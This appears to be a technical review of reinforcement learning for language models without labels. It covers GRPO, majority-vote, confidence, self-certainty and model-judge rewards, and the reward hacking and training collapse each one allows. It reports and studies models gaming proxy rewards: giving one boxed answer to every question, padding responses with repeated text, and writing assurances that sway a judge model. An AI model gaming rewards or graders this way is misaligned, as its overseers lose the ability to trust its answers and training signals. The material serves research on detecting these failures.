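# Reward hacking and training collapse in language-model reinforcement learning without labels

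## Training a language model by reinforcement without labels

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a training stage in which a language model answers questions, a program scores the answers, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The program usually scores an answer by comparing it with a label, which is a trusted reference answer. Since 2025, many research groups have run the same procedure without labels. They compute the score from the model's own behaviour, using how often its answers agree with one another, how much probability it gives them, or how it grades them. Accuracy often rises at first, sometimes almost as fast as with labels. In many runs it later falls while the score keeps rising, and in the worst cases the model ends up giving the same answer to every question.

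### One training step

The *policy* is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and a *rollout* is one full response sampled from it. In each step, the trainer draws a batch of questions, samples several rollouts per question, assigns each rollout a reward, and updates the weights to make the better rollouts more probable and the worse ones less probable. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used 16 questions per step and 32 rollouts per question. When the reward is 1 for a final answer that passes a check, usually against a label, and 0 otherwise, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe that replaced a learned reward model with a deterministic check.

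A raw reward of 1 is hard to use on its own. If the policy already gets a question right every time, one more right answer carries no information, whereas a single right answer among many wrong ones deserves a strong push. The optimiser therefore works with an *advantage*, the reward measured against what the policy normally earns on that question. An older algorithm, PPO, estimates the normal reward with a second network about as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops that network and compares each rollout with the others for the same question. Take a group of rollouts whose rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The advantage of rollout $i$, which earned the reward $r_i$, is

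$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Every token in a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage's size. Because the advantage depends only on comparisons within the group, practitioners often run GRPO with far more samples per question than PPO, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, whether they are all right or all wrong, their advantages are zero and their rewards have no effect on the update.

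Two brakes keep the policy from moving too fast or too far. The first is clipping: GRPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when the rollout was sampled, and stops crediting further change once the ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before training. Leaving the clipping aside, the objective is

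$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big]$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ a response, $\pi_\theta$ the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model, and $\beta$ the price of distance. *DeepSeekMath* used $\beta = 0.04$, Shafayat and colleagues 0.001, and some recent work, *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) for one, leaves the penalty out.

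For a fixed reward, the best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) starts from this known solution, which only reweights responses that the reference model could already produce. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a typical penalty of $\beta = 0.04$, the odds of a rewarded response against an unrewarded one grow by a factor of $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. A penalty this weak may slow the policy's movement away from the reference model, but it hardly limits where a long run ends up.

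### Why people drop the labels

The most obvious reason to train without labels is that reference answers take a lot of work to write, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DE-Venus*. These answers are even scarcer in specialised fields, where few people could write them. Unlabelled questions are much easier to find.

The other reason concerns future models. He et al. argue that as models reach or pass human expertise in a field, reliable reference answers become harder to obtain at any price, and Shafayat et al. have in mind settings where no human knows the solution. Most of the experiments, though, use competition mathematics problems with known answers, which the researchers withhold from the optimiser but need in order to measure whether accuracy rose or fell. The evidence on questions that no one can check is therefore mostly extrapolation.

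### From classifiers to test-time reinforcement learning

Training a model on its own predictions is an older idea than language models. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), Grandvalet and Bengio trained classifiers on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. They added a term to the usual training objective that favours low entropy on the unlabelled examples. Entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are, so low entropy means high certainty. The method relies on the classes being well separated. On artificial data where the unlabelled examples carried no useful information, the entropy term's weight, chosen by cross-validation, was close to zero, and the classifier did about as well as one trained on the labelled examples alone.

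Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, treated the class with the highest predicted probability as the true one, and chose it again at every weight update. The term *pseudo-label* has since come to mean any model-produced answer used as the reference. With 600 labelled images of handwritten digits and a large unlabelled set, Lee's method reduced test error from 8.57% to 5.03%. Lee also argued that training on pseudo-labels is in effect entropy minimisation, and warned that giving them too much weight disrupts learning even on the labelled examples.

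In both cases, training used a labelled term alongside the unlabelled one throughout. *Tent* (2020) removed the labelled term and adapted an already trained classifier to new data at test time, without supervision, by minimising the entropy of its predictions. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) later found in *The Entropy Enigma* that this kind of adaptation raises accuracy for a few steps but lowers it after many. Label-free training of language models later had much the same problem.

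Language models made it possible to get pseudo-labels in a new way, by sampling many solutions to a problem and counting the final answers. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) used the count only to pick an answer, with no training. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Huang, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned a model of 540 billion parameters on its own solutions to unlabelled questions, chosen for high agreement on the final answer. This raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 74.4% to 82.1%. *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation* (2023) then used reinforcement learning, with the model's evaluation of its own text as the reward.

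*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the vote to set rewards during reinforcement learning. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, a form of test-time training in which the model trains on the unlabelled test questions before answering them. For each question, the trainer samples 64 rollouts, extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label. The *majority-vote reward* is 1 for a rollout that ends in that answer and 0 for any other. GRPO then updates the policy on 32 of the rollouts, and the next vote comes from the updated policy.

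Training without labels raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition problems. On MATH-500, a broader set of problems, its learning curve stayed close to that of a run trained on the true answers to the same test questions. A smaller model finished more than 20 points above the accuracy of its own initial majority vote on the AMC competition problems. That initial accuracy is roughly the ceiling one would expect for training on a fixed set of votes. But the 7B model fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to 0% on AIME.

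### Eight rollouts for one question

A small case shows what the majority-vote reward does when the vote is wrong. Suppose the true answer to a question is 7, and eight rollouts end in 12, 12, 12, 12, 7, 7, 3 and 9. The pseudo-label is 12. Four rollouts earn 1 and four earn 0, so the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation, taken over the whole group, is also 0.5. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation instead gets advantages of ±0.94 rather than ±1.)

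| Final answer | Rollouts | Majority-vote reward | Advantage | Reward with the true label | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

The update makes the four wrong majority rollouts more likely and all the others, including the two correct ones, less likely. An update based on labels would have done nearly the reverse. In the next round, 12 will probably win the majority vote by a wider margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this self-reinforcing cycle for popular wrong answers.

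The advantage formula penalizes minority answers more heavily as they become rarer. If a share $m$ of the rollouts gives the majority answer, each of those rollouts gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-m)/m}$ and each of the others gets $-\sqrt{m/(1-m)}$. When seven of the eight rollouts give the answer 12, each of the seven gets +0.38, while the remaining one, which may well be correct, gets −2.65.

Later experiments use two measures of how often this happens. *Label accuracy* is the share of questions whose pseudo-label is correct. *Reward accuracy* is the share of rollouts that get the same reward from the proxy as they would from the true label. In the example, the pseudo-label is wrong and only the rollouts ending in 3 and 9 get the correct reward, so reward accuracy is 2 in 8, or 25%. On AIME 2024, Zuo and colleagues found that early in training the vote was right on only 37% of questions,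 but 92% of the rewards were correct. They attribute this to a "Lucky Hit", in which a wrong answer that differs from a wrong pseudo-label still correctly gets zero reward. The model's errors were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions.

That 92% reward accuracy is probably less reassuring than it sounds, because it counts a correct reward of 0 as much as a correct reward of 1. On a question with a wrong pseudo-label, the update reinforces only wrong rollouts. It reinforces them more strongly when the votes are scattered, since rollouts that match a wrong pseudo-label with a sixth of the votes get an advantage of about +2.2. The large gains on AIME must therefore come in large part from the questions where the vote was right, and from whatever carries over from one question to another.

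Drawing more samples corrects only some of the vote's errors. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the error into two components. The policy may prefer 12 to the correct answer, 7, on average, and then more rollouts will not change the result. Or it may prefer 7 but happen to produce 12 more often in eight draws, and then a larger sample would correct the vote. The trainer receives the same eight answers in both cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that the first kind of error generally cannot be identified without outside supervision. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that the most frequent answer is not always correct, especially on complex reasoning tasks.

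### Reward hacking and collapse

Agreement is a *proxy reward* here, which means the run optimises it in place of correctness, the quantity its owner cares about. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward without making answers more correct. For example, if a policy's votes for the incorrect answer 12 rise from four to eight, its reward on that question doubles, but it loses its two correct answers.

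Later experiments with the same reward contradict Zuo and colleagues' expectation that the majority vote would mitigate reward hacking. Shafayat and colleagues attribute this to the objective, which rewards only consistency. A policy can therefore earn the maximum reward by giving an identical response to every prompt, a fixed wrong answer to each question, or the correct answer every time. A run drifts towards whichever of these policies is easiest to reach from the starting model.

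*Collapse* is a lasting fall in true accuracy during a run while the proxy reward stays high or rises. Reward hacking can occur on some questions without causing collapse, because overall accuracy can still rise if the vote is right often enough on others. A run collapses only when the damage permanently outweighs the gains. A temporary dip in accuracy is not collapse, nor is a fall in both reward and accuracy, which suggests an ordinary training failure.

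He and colleagues call this failure "model collapse", which causes some confusion because the term has an older and better-known meaning. It usually refers to the degradation of a series of models, each trained on text its predecessors generated, in which rare content disappears and the output grows more uniform with each generation. This can happen without any reward. The collapse in label-free reinforcement learning happens to a single model within a single run and is identified by the gap between reward and accuracy. Output can become less varied in both cases, but a remedy for one, such as mixing human-written text back into the training data, will not necessarily work for the other.

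A *label-free reward* is any reward computed only from unlabelled questions or unlabelled text. This includes votes, measures of the policy's confidence, a model's judgement of its own answers, and checks by outside programs that need no reference answer. It excludes reward models trained on human preferences, which depend on human judgements even where no reference answer exists. Yang and colleagues distinguish label-free methods from semi-supervised ones, which add a small trusted subset to a large unlabelled pool. Semi-supervised methods matter here as remedies because the few labels anchor a mostly label-free reward to correctness, much as labelled examples provided an anchor in Grandvalet and Bengio's work.

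## Label-free rewards and how each can be exploited

He et al. call votes and confidence scores intrinsic rewards because both come from the policy alone, without an outside tool such as a compiler or proof checker. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists more than a dozen recent systems in which models also write the training questions, but the answers still need a reward.

Each reward depends on the assumption that the quantity it measures is tied to correctness. This assumption may hold for the starting model but fail after training, because training changes the behaviour that the reward measures. The optimiser can reinforce only what the policy samples, so an exploit must first appear by chance in a rollout. The first exploits to worry about are therefore those that differ only slightly from what the policy already writes.

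### Agreement between answers

For $N$ rollouts $y_1,\dots,y_N$ to a question $x$, with $\mathrm{ans}(y)$ standing for the final answer of $y$, the majority-vote reward is

$$r(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\Big[\mathrm{ans}(y)=\arg\max_{a}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{ans}(y_i)=a]\Big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The assumption is that correct solutions arrive at the same answer while mistakes scatter. Shafayat and colleagues put this more exactly as a *generation-verification gap*: a procedure that picks one response out of several is right more often than a single response is. They found such a gap for the majority vote on three test sets with the untrained model. That is evidence about the start of a run only.

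The easiest way for a policy to win every vote is to give the same answer to every question. This requires learning only one answer, rather than a separate wrong answer for each question, and it also works on questions the policy has never seen. Shafayat and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they trained on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems. After 1,200 steps, the model responded to every prompt with a few incoherent tokens and the final answer 1, in the "boxed" format from which a program extracts answers. One prompt asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. Before training, the model had begun a sensible count, which leads to the correct answer, 8. After training, its whole response was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1.

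The reward depends only on the boxed answer, so the text before it can decay without lowering the reward. That text can also stay intact, as Rahman, Shen and colleagues found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model, on science questions, rewarding answers that matched the vote over 16 responses and updating the policy on 8 of them. At step 846 the policy still reasoned well. It worked out the right mass, 68.4 g, for a question about preparing a sucrose solution of a certain concentration with 100 g of water, but then boxed 0. It also derived the right maximum speed, $\tau_0/k$, for a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ against friction proportional to its speed, and again boxed 0. All the rollouts agreed on the boxed answer, so each earned the full reward.

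This second case is harder to judge, because a reviewer who reads a sample of the reasoning could easily take the policy for a competent one. Checking whether the final answers to unrelated questions are the same catches both cases. The two runs may have settled on 1 and 0 because small whole numbers are common answers in mathematics and science. Some rollouts will therefore end in them on many questions, and the vote can then amplify them.

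Exact voting needs short final answers that a program can compare. EMPO, a method from 2025, relaxes this by grouping the responses to a question into clusters with the same meaning. He and colleagues give its reward as the size of the response's own cluster relative to the number of rollouts $G$:

$$r(x,y)=\frac{|C(y)|}{G}$$

This reward relies on the same assumption as the vote, but it gives every answer some reward. In the earlier example, eight rollouts end in 12, 12, 12, 12, 7, 7, 3 and 9, and 7 is correct. Each 12 gets a reward of 0.5, each 7 gets 0.25, and the 3 and the 9 get 0.125 each. After normalisation within the group, the advantages are about +0.96 for 12, −0.58 for 7 and −1.35 for 3 and 9. The correct answer is penalised less than under the plain vote, where its advantage was −1, but the update still makes it less likely and 12 more likely.

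On average, a policy's reward under EMPO is the sum of the squared probabilities of its answers, which is the chance that two independent rollouts fall in the same cluster. That chance reaches its maximum of 1 when all rollouts give the same answer, so a constant answer exploits this reward as well as it exploits the vote. With free text, a policy can probably also exploit the reward by writing replies so general that the clustering program puts them all in one cluster, whatever the question.

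### Probability and entropy of the response

Confidence rewards need no comparison between rollouts. They use the probabilities that the policy computes anyway while it generates text. Write $\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})$ for the probability of the token $y_t$ given the question and all earlier tokens, and $|y|$ for the number of tokens in the response. The simplest confidence reward, which He and colleagues attribute to a method called RLSC, is the probability of the entire response:

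$$r_{\text{prob}}(x,y)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})$$

Rewarding a response by the probability the model assigns to it assumes that more probable responses are more likely to be correct. Averaged over the policy's own rollouts, this reward equals the chance that two rollouts for the same prompt match word for word. This is much stricter than agreement in a vote, because two correct solutions with different wording count as a disagreement. Short texts match far more often than long ones, so the policy can raise its reward by writing shorter responses.

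Two further rewards average over the tokens. He and colleagues list both under EM-RL, a 2025 method by Agarwal and colleagues, and the second also under RENT, by Prabhudesai and colleagues. The first is the average log-probability of the tokens in the response, which they call trajectory-level entropy. If $p_t$ is the probability that the policy gave to the $t$-th token, the reward is

$$r_{\text{traj}}=\frac{\log p_1+\log p_2+\dots+\log p_{|y|}}{|y|}$$

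The second, token-level entropy, looks at the whole distribution from which the policy drew each token:

$$r_{\text{ent}}(x,y)=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which is 0 when one token has all the probability. Both rewards are based on the assumption that a policy is less certain when it is about to make a mistake.

None of the three formulas measures whether the answer is right. To see which responses they favour, suppose a policy can respond to a hard question in three ways. It can guess in 5 tokens, each with probability 0.70. It can write a worked solution of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.95. Or it can write the same solution and then repeat a stock phrase for another 600 tokens. Language models predict a phrase with near certainty once it has recurred a few times, so let each of these extra tokens have probability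 0.999. To compute the entropy, assume the remaining probability at each position goes to a single alternative token.

| Response | Tokens | Sequence probability | Average log-probability | Negative token-level entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare guess | 5 | 0.168 | −0.357 | −0.611 |
| Worked solution | 200 | 0.000035 | −0.051 | −0.199 |
| Worked solution with repeated phrase | 800 | 0.000019 | −0.014 | −0.056 |

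Sequence probability ranks the bare guess first by a factor of several thousand, even though the policy is much less sure of each token in the guess. Every additional token multiplies the reward by a number below 1, so a long solution can score well only if its tokens are almost certain. In a GRPO group of seven worked solutions and one bare guess, the guess gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each solution about −0.38, so one bare guess in eight rollouts is enough to start moving training towards short answers.

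The two averages rank the responses in opposite order. The repeated phrase adds hundreds of tokens that the model is certain of, which raises the average without making the model more certain of the solution. More repetition raises the average further, up to the limit on response length. A policy can therefore earn a better score by adding text to a wrong solution and leaving the solution unchanged.

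The division by $|y|$ matters when implementing these rewards, because He et al. describe trajectory-level entropy in their text as the total log-probability of the response, but their formula divides that total by the length. The undivided total is the logarithm of the sequence probability, so it ranks responses in the same order as the product does and would favour short answers rather than repetition.

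RLSF, one variant in their list, avoids both length effects in principle. It uses only the tokens of the final answer, measuring the probability gap between the top two candidates at each position, so padding the reasoning does not directly increase the reward. A policy can still maximise this reward by being fully confident in every final answer, right or wrong. He and colleagues did not include RLSF in their experiments.

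### Self-certainty

Self-certainty is the reward of Intuitor, a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues. It measures how far the policy's next-token distribution is from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. The measure is the KL divergence, averaged over the response:

$$r_{\text{sc}}(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)$$

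For a vocabulary $V$ of $|V|$ tokens, the divergence at one position comes to

$$-\log|V|-\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\log\pi_\theta(v|x,y_{<t})$$

Self-certainty also assumes that a confident policy is usually correct. He et al. call it functionally similar to a low-entropy reward, but the two can differ because self-certainty gives equal weight to every token in the vocabulary, including the tens of thousands that the policy would never choose.

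Self-certainty largely measures how thoroughly the policy excludes the alternatives. Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. If the policy gives them probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, self-certainty is about 2.08 and entropy is 0.17. If it gives two of them 49.99% each and the others 0.01% each, self-certainty rises to about 3.57, even though entropy also rises, to 0.70. A policy split between 7 and 12 can therefore score very well if it gives everything else almost no probability.

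He and colleagues note that under the other confidence rewards, a more probable response generally earns a higher reward, which directly increases its probability at the next update. Self-certainty lacks this direct link because the reward can be high even when the policy samples a very improbable token, as long as the distribution is sharply peaked. They still expect self-certainty to sharpen the policy, but less aggressively. Self-certainty is also averaged over tokens, so predictable padding should raise it just as it raises the two entropy rewards.

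### Five rewards on the same model

He et al. tested how well the formulas predict the failures. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning, on DAPO-17k with each of five rewards: majority vote, self-certainty, trajectory-level entropy, token-level entropy and sequence probability. They used GRPO, by default with 64 questions per step, 8 rollouts per question, responses of up to 7,168 tokens and no KL penalty, and tuned the settings separately for each reward. They measured accuracy on three sets of competition problems. Confidence rewards produce no pseudo-label, so they calculated label accuracy for these rewards using the final answer of the highest-scoring rollout.

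Training on sequence probability ended in *length collapse*, in which responses became too short and the policy's entropy fell. Both entropy rewards ended in *repetition collapse*, in which the policy lowers its average entropy by filling responses with repeated text, without solving more problems. Majority vote and self-certainty degraded most slowly. They kept higher accuracy and label accuracy than the other rewards and did not collapse within one pass through the data, although majority vote did collapse in longer runs.

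He and colleagues suggest that dividing by length, for instance by using the average log-probability, would probably reduce the bias towards short answers. They are probably right, but the average log-probability is also the formula they list for trajectory-level entropy, and the run with that reward collapsed into repetition. Length normalisation alone therefore seems to replace the bias towards short answers with one towards repetition.

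They attribute the slower decline of the majority vote to its comparing only final answers. It doesn't score individual tokens, so it rewards neither padding nor brevity. They attribute self-certainty's slower decline to the gentler pull of the uniform reference. Self-certainty may also do less damage because it changes the policy very little. When they varied the number of rollouts, it was stable throughout but hardly improved accuracy.

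Rahman and colleagues also tested self-certainty, which did worse than majority vote and led to a collapse in accuracy for every combination of model and subject they tried. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics, majority vote remained stable while self-certainty collapsed after about 200 steps. Run length does not explain why the two studies disagree, because one pass through DAPO-17k at 64 questions per step takes about 270 steps. But the models differed, and Rahman and colleagues used only 1,024 questions, so their policy had probably seen each one a dozen times before the collapse. Neither result shows how self-certainty behaves in general, and its success on one 1.7B model is weak evidence that it is a safe default.

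### A model as the judge

A trainer can also ask a language model whether the answer is correct and use its verdict as the reward. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, call their version of this RLME. The judge receives the problem, the full solution and the extracted final answer, followed by a general question $q$ such as "Is the answer correct?" With one judge $\pi_\phi$ and one question, the reward is the log-probability of a positive reply:

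$$r(x,y)=\log\pi_\phi(\text{Yes}\,|\,x,y,q)$$

The full method takes a weighted sum over several questions and judges. The verdict is a probability rather than a yes or no, so two solutions that the judge would accept can still receive different rewards. The method assumes that checking a solution is easier than finding one.

In their main experiment, Rentschler and Roberts trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K, using the policy's current weights as the judge, so the judge changed with every update. They computed advantages by subtracting the group's mean reward but did not divide by the standard deviation, because that would weight questions differently according to their difficulty. A comparison run used the true answers and was otherwise identical. Across six trials, accuracy under self-judging rose from roughly 30% to over 90% and stayed close to that of the run with labels. Part of this gain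 may come from learning to finish a solution and box the answer where the program can extract it, but the model in the comparison run had to learn this too, so the judge's verdict was evidently a useful signal at this stage.

They then repeated the run and trained far past the point where accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy eventually dropped sharply. They read the outputs and found that the reasoning had become formulaic and had little to do with the problem. The policy produced assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer" and repeated its final answer over and over. Rentschler and Roberts attribute the success of these phrases to *acquiescence bias*, a term from survey research for the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

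This reward can be exploited because the policy writes a large part of the judge's prompt. Any wording that raises the probability of "Yes" raises the reward, whether it proves the result or only asserts it. On a difficult problem, the policy can confidently assert a result in a few tokens but may be unable to prove it correctly.

Shared weights, which could let the policy train its own judge to be lenient, are probably not the main cause of the late collapse. Advantages depend on differences within a group, so a judge that became equally lenient towards all rollouts would give the optimiser nothing to reinforce. In a separate experiment, Rentschler and Roberts also found little difference between the live judge and a frozen copy of the starting model. Accuracy also peaked and then declined with frozen judges from two other model families, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3. Averaging the verdicts of several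 judges did not prevent the late collapse, but giving the judge the true answer to a small share of the questions largely did.

### Exploits and their symptoms

The table lists the easiest way to exploit each reward and the sign of it visible in logs or sample outputs. Both entries for semantic clusters and the exploit for self-certainty are inferred from the reward formulas. The other rows describe failures seen in training runs.

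| Reward | Cheapest exploit | Visible symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Give one final answer to every question | The same boxed answer on unrelated questions, after either nonsense or sound reasoning; agreement close to 100% |
| Semantic clusters (EMPO) | Give one answer to everything, or replies too general to tell apart | A single large cluster for almost every question |
| Sequence probability (RLSC) | Answer in as few tokens as possible | Response length and entropy fall together |
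| Average log-probability and token-level entropy (EM-RL, RENT) | Pad the response with predictable text | Recurring phrases, with entropy close to zero |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | Write text in which almost every alternative token is ruled out | No characteristic text pattern; accuracy declines slowly in some runs and collapses in others |
| Model judge (RLME) | Assure the judge that the answer is correct | Stock phrases of certainty, a final answer repeated many times, and a rising probability of "Yes" |

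## How a training run rises and falls, and how to catch it

A policy usually improves before it finds one of these exploits. For the first few hundred steps, a run that will later collapse can look much like one trained on labels.

### Two runs on DAPO

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO dataset twice, once with the majority-vote reward and once with a reward based on the true answers. They used RLOO, a relative of GRPO that subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts in the group from each rollout's reward and does not divide by the standard deviation. They tracked accuracy on three sets of competition problems, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, averaged over 32 answers per problem.

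At first, the majority-vote run improved as quickly as the labelled run. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the labelled run's final performance. Accuracy then collapsed on all three test sets, while the labelled run continued to improve. As accuracy fell, the proxy reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. By the end, the model answered every prompt with a boxed 1.

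At 16 questions per step, 600 steps cover fewer than 10,000 of DAPO's roughly 17,000 questions. The decline therefore began before the policy had trained on any question twice, so memorised pseudo-labels cannot have caused it. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO. On MATH-12K, an easier problem set, neither model collapsed within the training budget.

He et al. observed the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Early on, training on the majority vote matched or exceeded training on labels in test accuracy. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy fell. To test whether poor settings caused the collapse, they varied the sampling temperature, mini-batch size, KL penalty and number of rollouts, one at a time. With the worst setting, training collapsed within 20 steps, while with the best ones it did not collapse during one pass through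 the data. They then combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, but the policy still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes.

They conclude that tuning changes when a run collapses but not whether it does, and suggest that the limit may be fundamental. The long run is good evidence that more tuning will not fix a majority-vote run. It is weaker evidence for a general limit, because it used one small model and one dataset, and none of the four settings they varied changes the source of the pseudo-labels.

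Both studies used 512 rollouts per step, but He and colleagues spread them over four times as many questions, so the step counts are not directly comparable. Their policy had worked through about 64,000 questions, counting repeats, when it collapsed, while Shafayat and colleagues' policy had worked through 6,400 to 9,600 when it peaked. Neither number is a safe length to assume for a new run.

Other groups have reported similar failures. *Co-rewarding* (2025) describes training on self-consistency that collapses once a persistent hacking strategy emerges. In *RLSR* (2025), a model judged its own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A program can check these solutions exactly, and in the failed runs the average reward the model gave itself drifted away from the average reward the program gave.

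### What the early gain consists of

Part of the early gain comes from learning the answer format. A base model, not trained to follow instructions, often works out an answer but does not put it where the checking program can extract it. The majority-vote reward can correct this by accident, because a rollout without an extractable answer cannot match the winning answer and earns 0. This works only if the program leaves missing answers out of the vote, since otherwise "no answer" can win. He and colleagues cite a similar explanation from Zhang and colleagues, that early gains under confidence rewards come from learning the correct output format.

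A badly chosen prompt makes this part of the gain look larger. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that the official chat template, the fixed text that wraps each question, substantially lowers the accuracy of the base models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A study that measures the starting model with this template underestimates the model's ability, then counts the recovery during training as learning.

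Another part comes from the model converging on the answers it already gave most often. Suppose a policy faces ten questions. On six of them, it gives the correct answer in 60% of rollouts. On the other four, it is correct in 20% of rollouts and gives a particular wrong answer more often. Its average accuracy is 44%. If training makes it give its most common answer every time, accuracy rises to 60%, although it has not learned to solve any new questions. It also now always misses the four questions it used to get right occasionally.

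He et al. looked for this effect by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. For each problem, they tracked the answer the policy gives when it always picks the most probable next token. On 22 problems, 100 passes of training made the policy more certain without changing whether that answer was correct. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

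Training on some questions also changes the answers to others, so convergence on each question's own answer cannot explain everything. In a follow-up, He and colleagues trained on single problems whose highest-scoring rollout was mostly wrong, and two unseen problems still turned from wrong to right. The same two had turned right in the first experiment, so their answers were probably easy to change. Zuo and colleagues' smaller model is better evidence of a gain beyond convergence, because it ended more than 20 points above its own initial vote on AMC. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the test questions themselves and found a more limited but still noticeable gain in majority-vote accuracy.

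Even a reward that carries no information can produce an early gain, so an early gain is not enough to show that a training method works. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues gave rollouts random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable checks, reports a resulting gain of 21.4 percentage points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, compared with 29.1 when the true answers were used. The DAPO run above used the same model, as did the run with the largest AIME gain reported by Zuo and colleagues. *Reasoning or Memorization?* replicated the effect and found that rewarding agreement with incorrect majority votes also raised this model's accuracy noticeably. The same rewards did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from another family, or made it worse.

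A random reward should teach a model nothing on average, because good and bad rollouts are equally likely to earn it. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, which stops the optimiser from crediting further change once a token's probability has grown by, for example, 20%. A token with probability 0.01 reaches that limit at 0.012. A token with probability 0.9 can never reach its limit, which would be 1.08. On this account, random rewards strengthen common tokens more freely than rare ones, which amplifies a habit the model already has. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this habit is reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps with mathematics.

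The rival explanation is contamination, meaning that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third view is that clipping has too small an effect to provide a learning signal and that stronger models tolerate random rewards better. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy. It also argues that its training data was not contaminated, because the datasets are not among Qwen2.5-Math's listed training sources. Checking that list is a weaker test than asking the model to complete the problems, and it doesn't settle whether the model had seen the test set.

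None of these explanations covers every case. Clipping cannot explain the early gains in He and colleagues' default runs, because those runs made one update per batch, so no probability had changed since sampling. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) challenges the third view. It compares two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, an openly documented model. One had trained on 3,896 billion tokens and the other on 5 billion more. Both were then trained on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed, so neither rollout quality nor chance can be the whole explanation. The difference must lie in how each checkpoint responds to the updates.

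### Controls for a fair test

A learning curve that starts at the base model's raw score mixes all these effects. Most of them are fairly cheap to separate.

Gains from formatting are the easiest to detect. The trainer can measure the untrained model with several prompts, use the best result as the baseline, and report how many answers the grading program extracted. Suppose a model boxes 60% of its answers and half of the boxed ones are right, so its accuracy is 30%. If training raises the boxed share to 96% and half are still right, accuracy rises to 48% through formatting alone.

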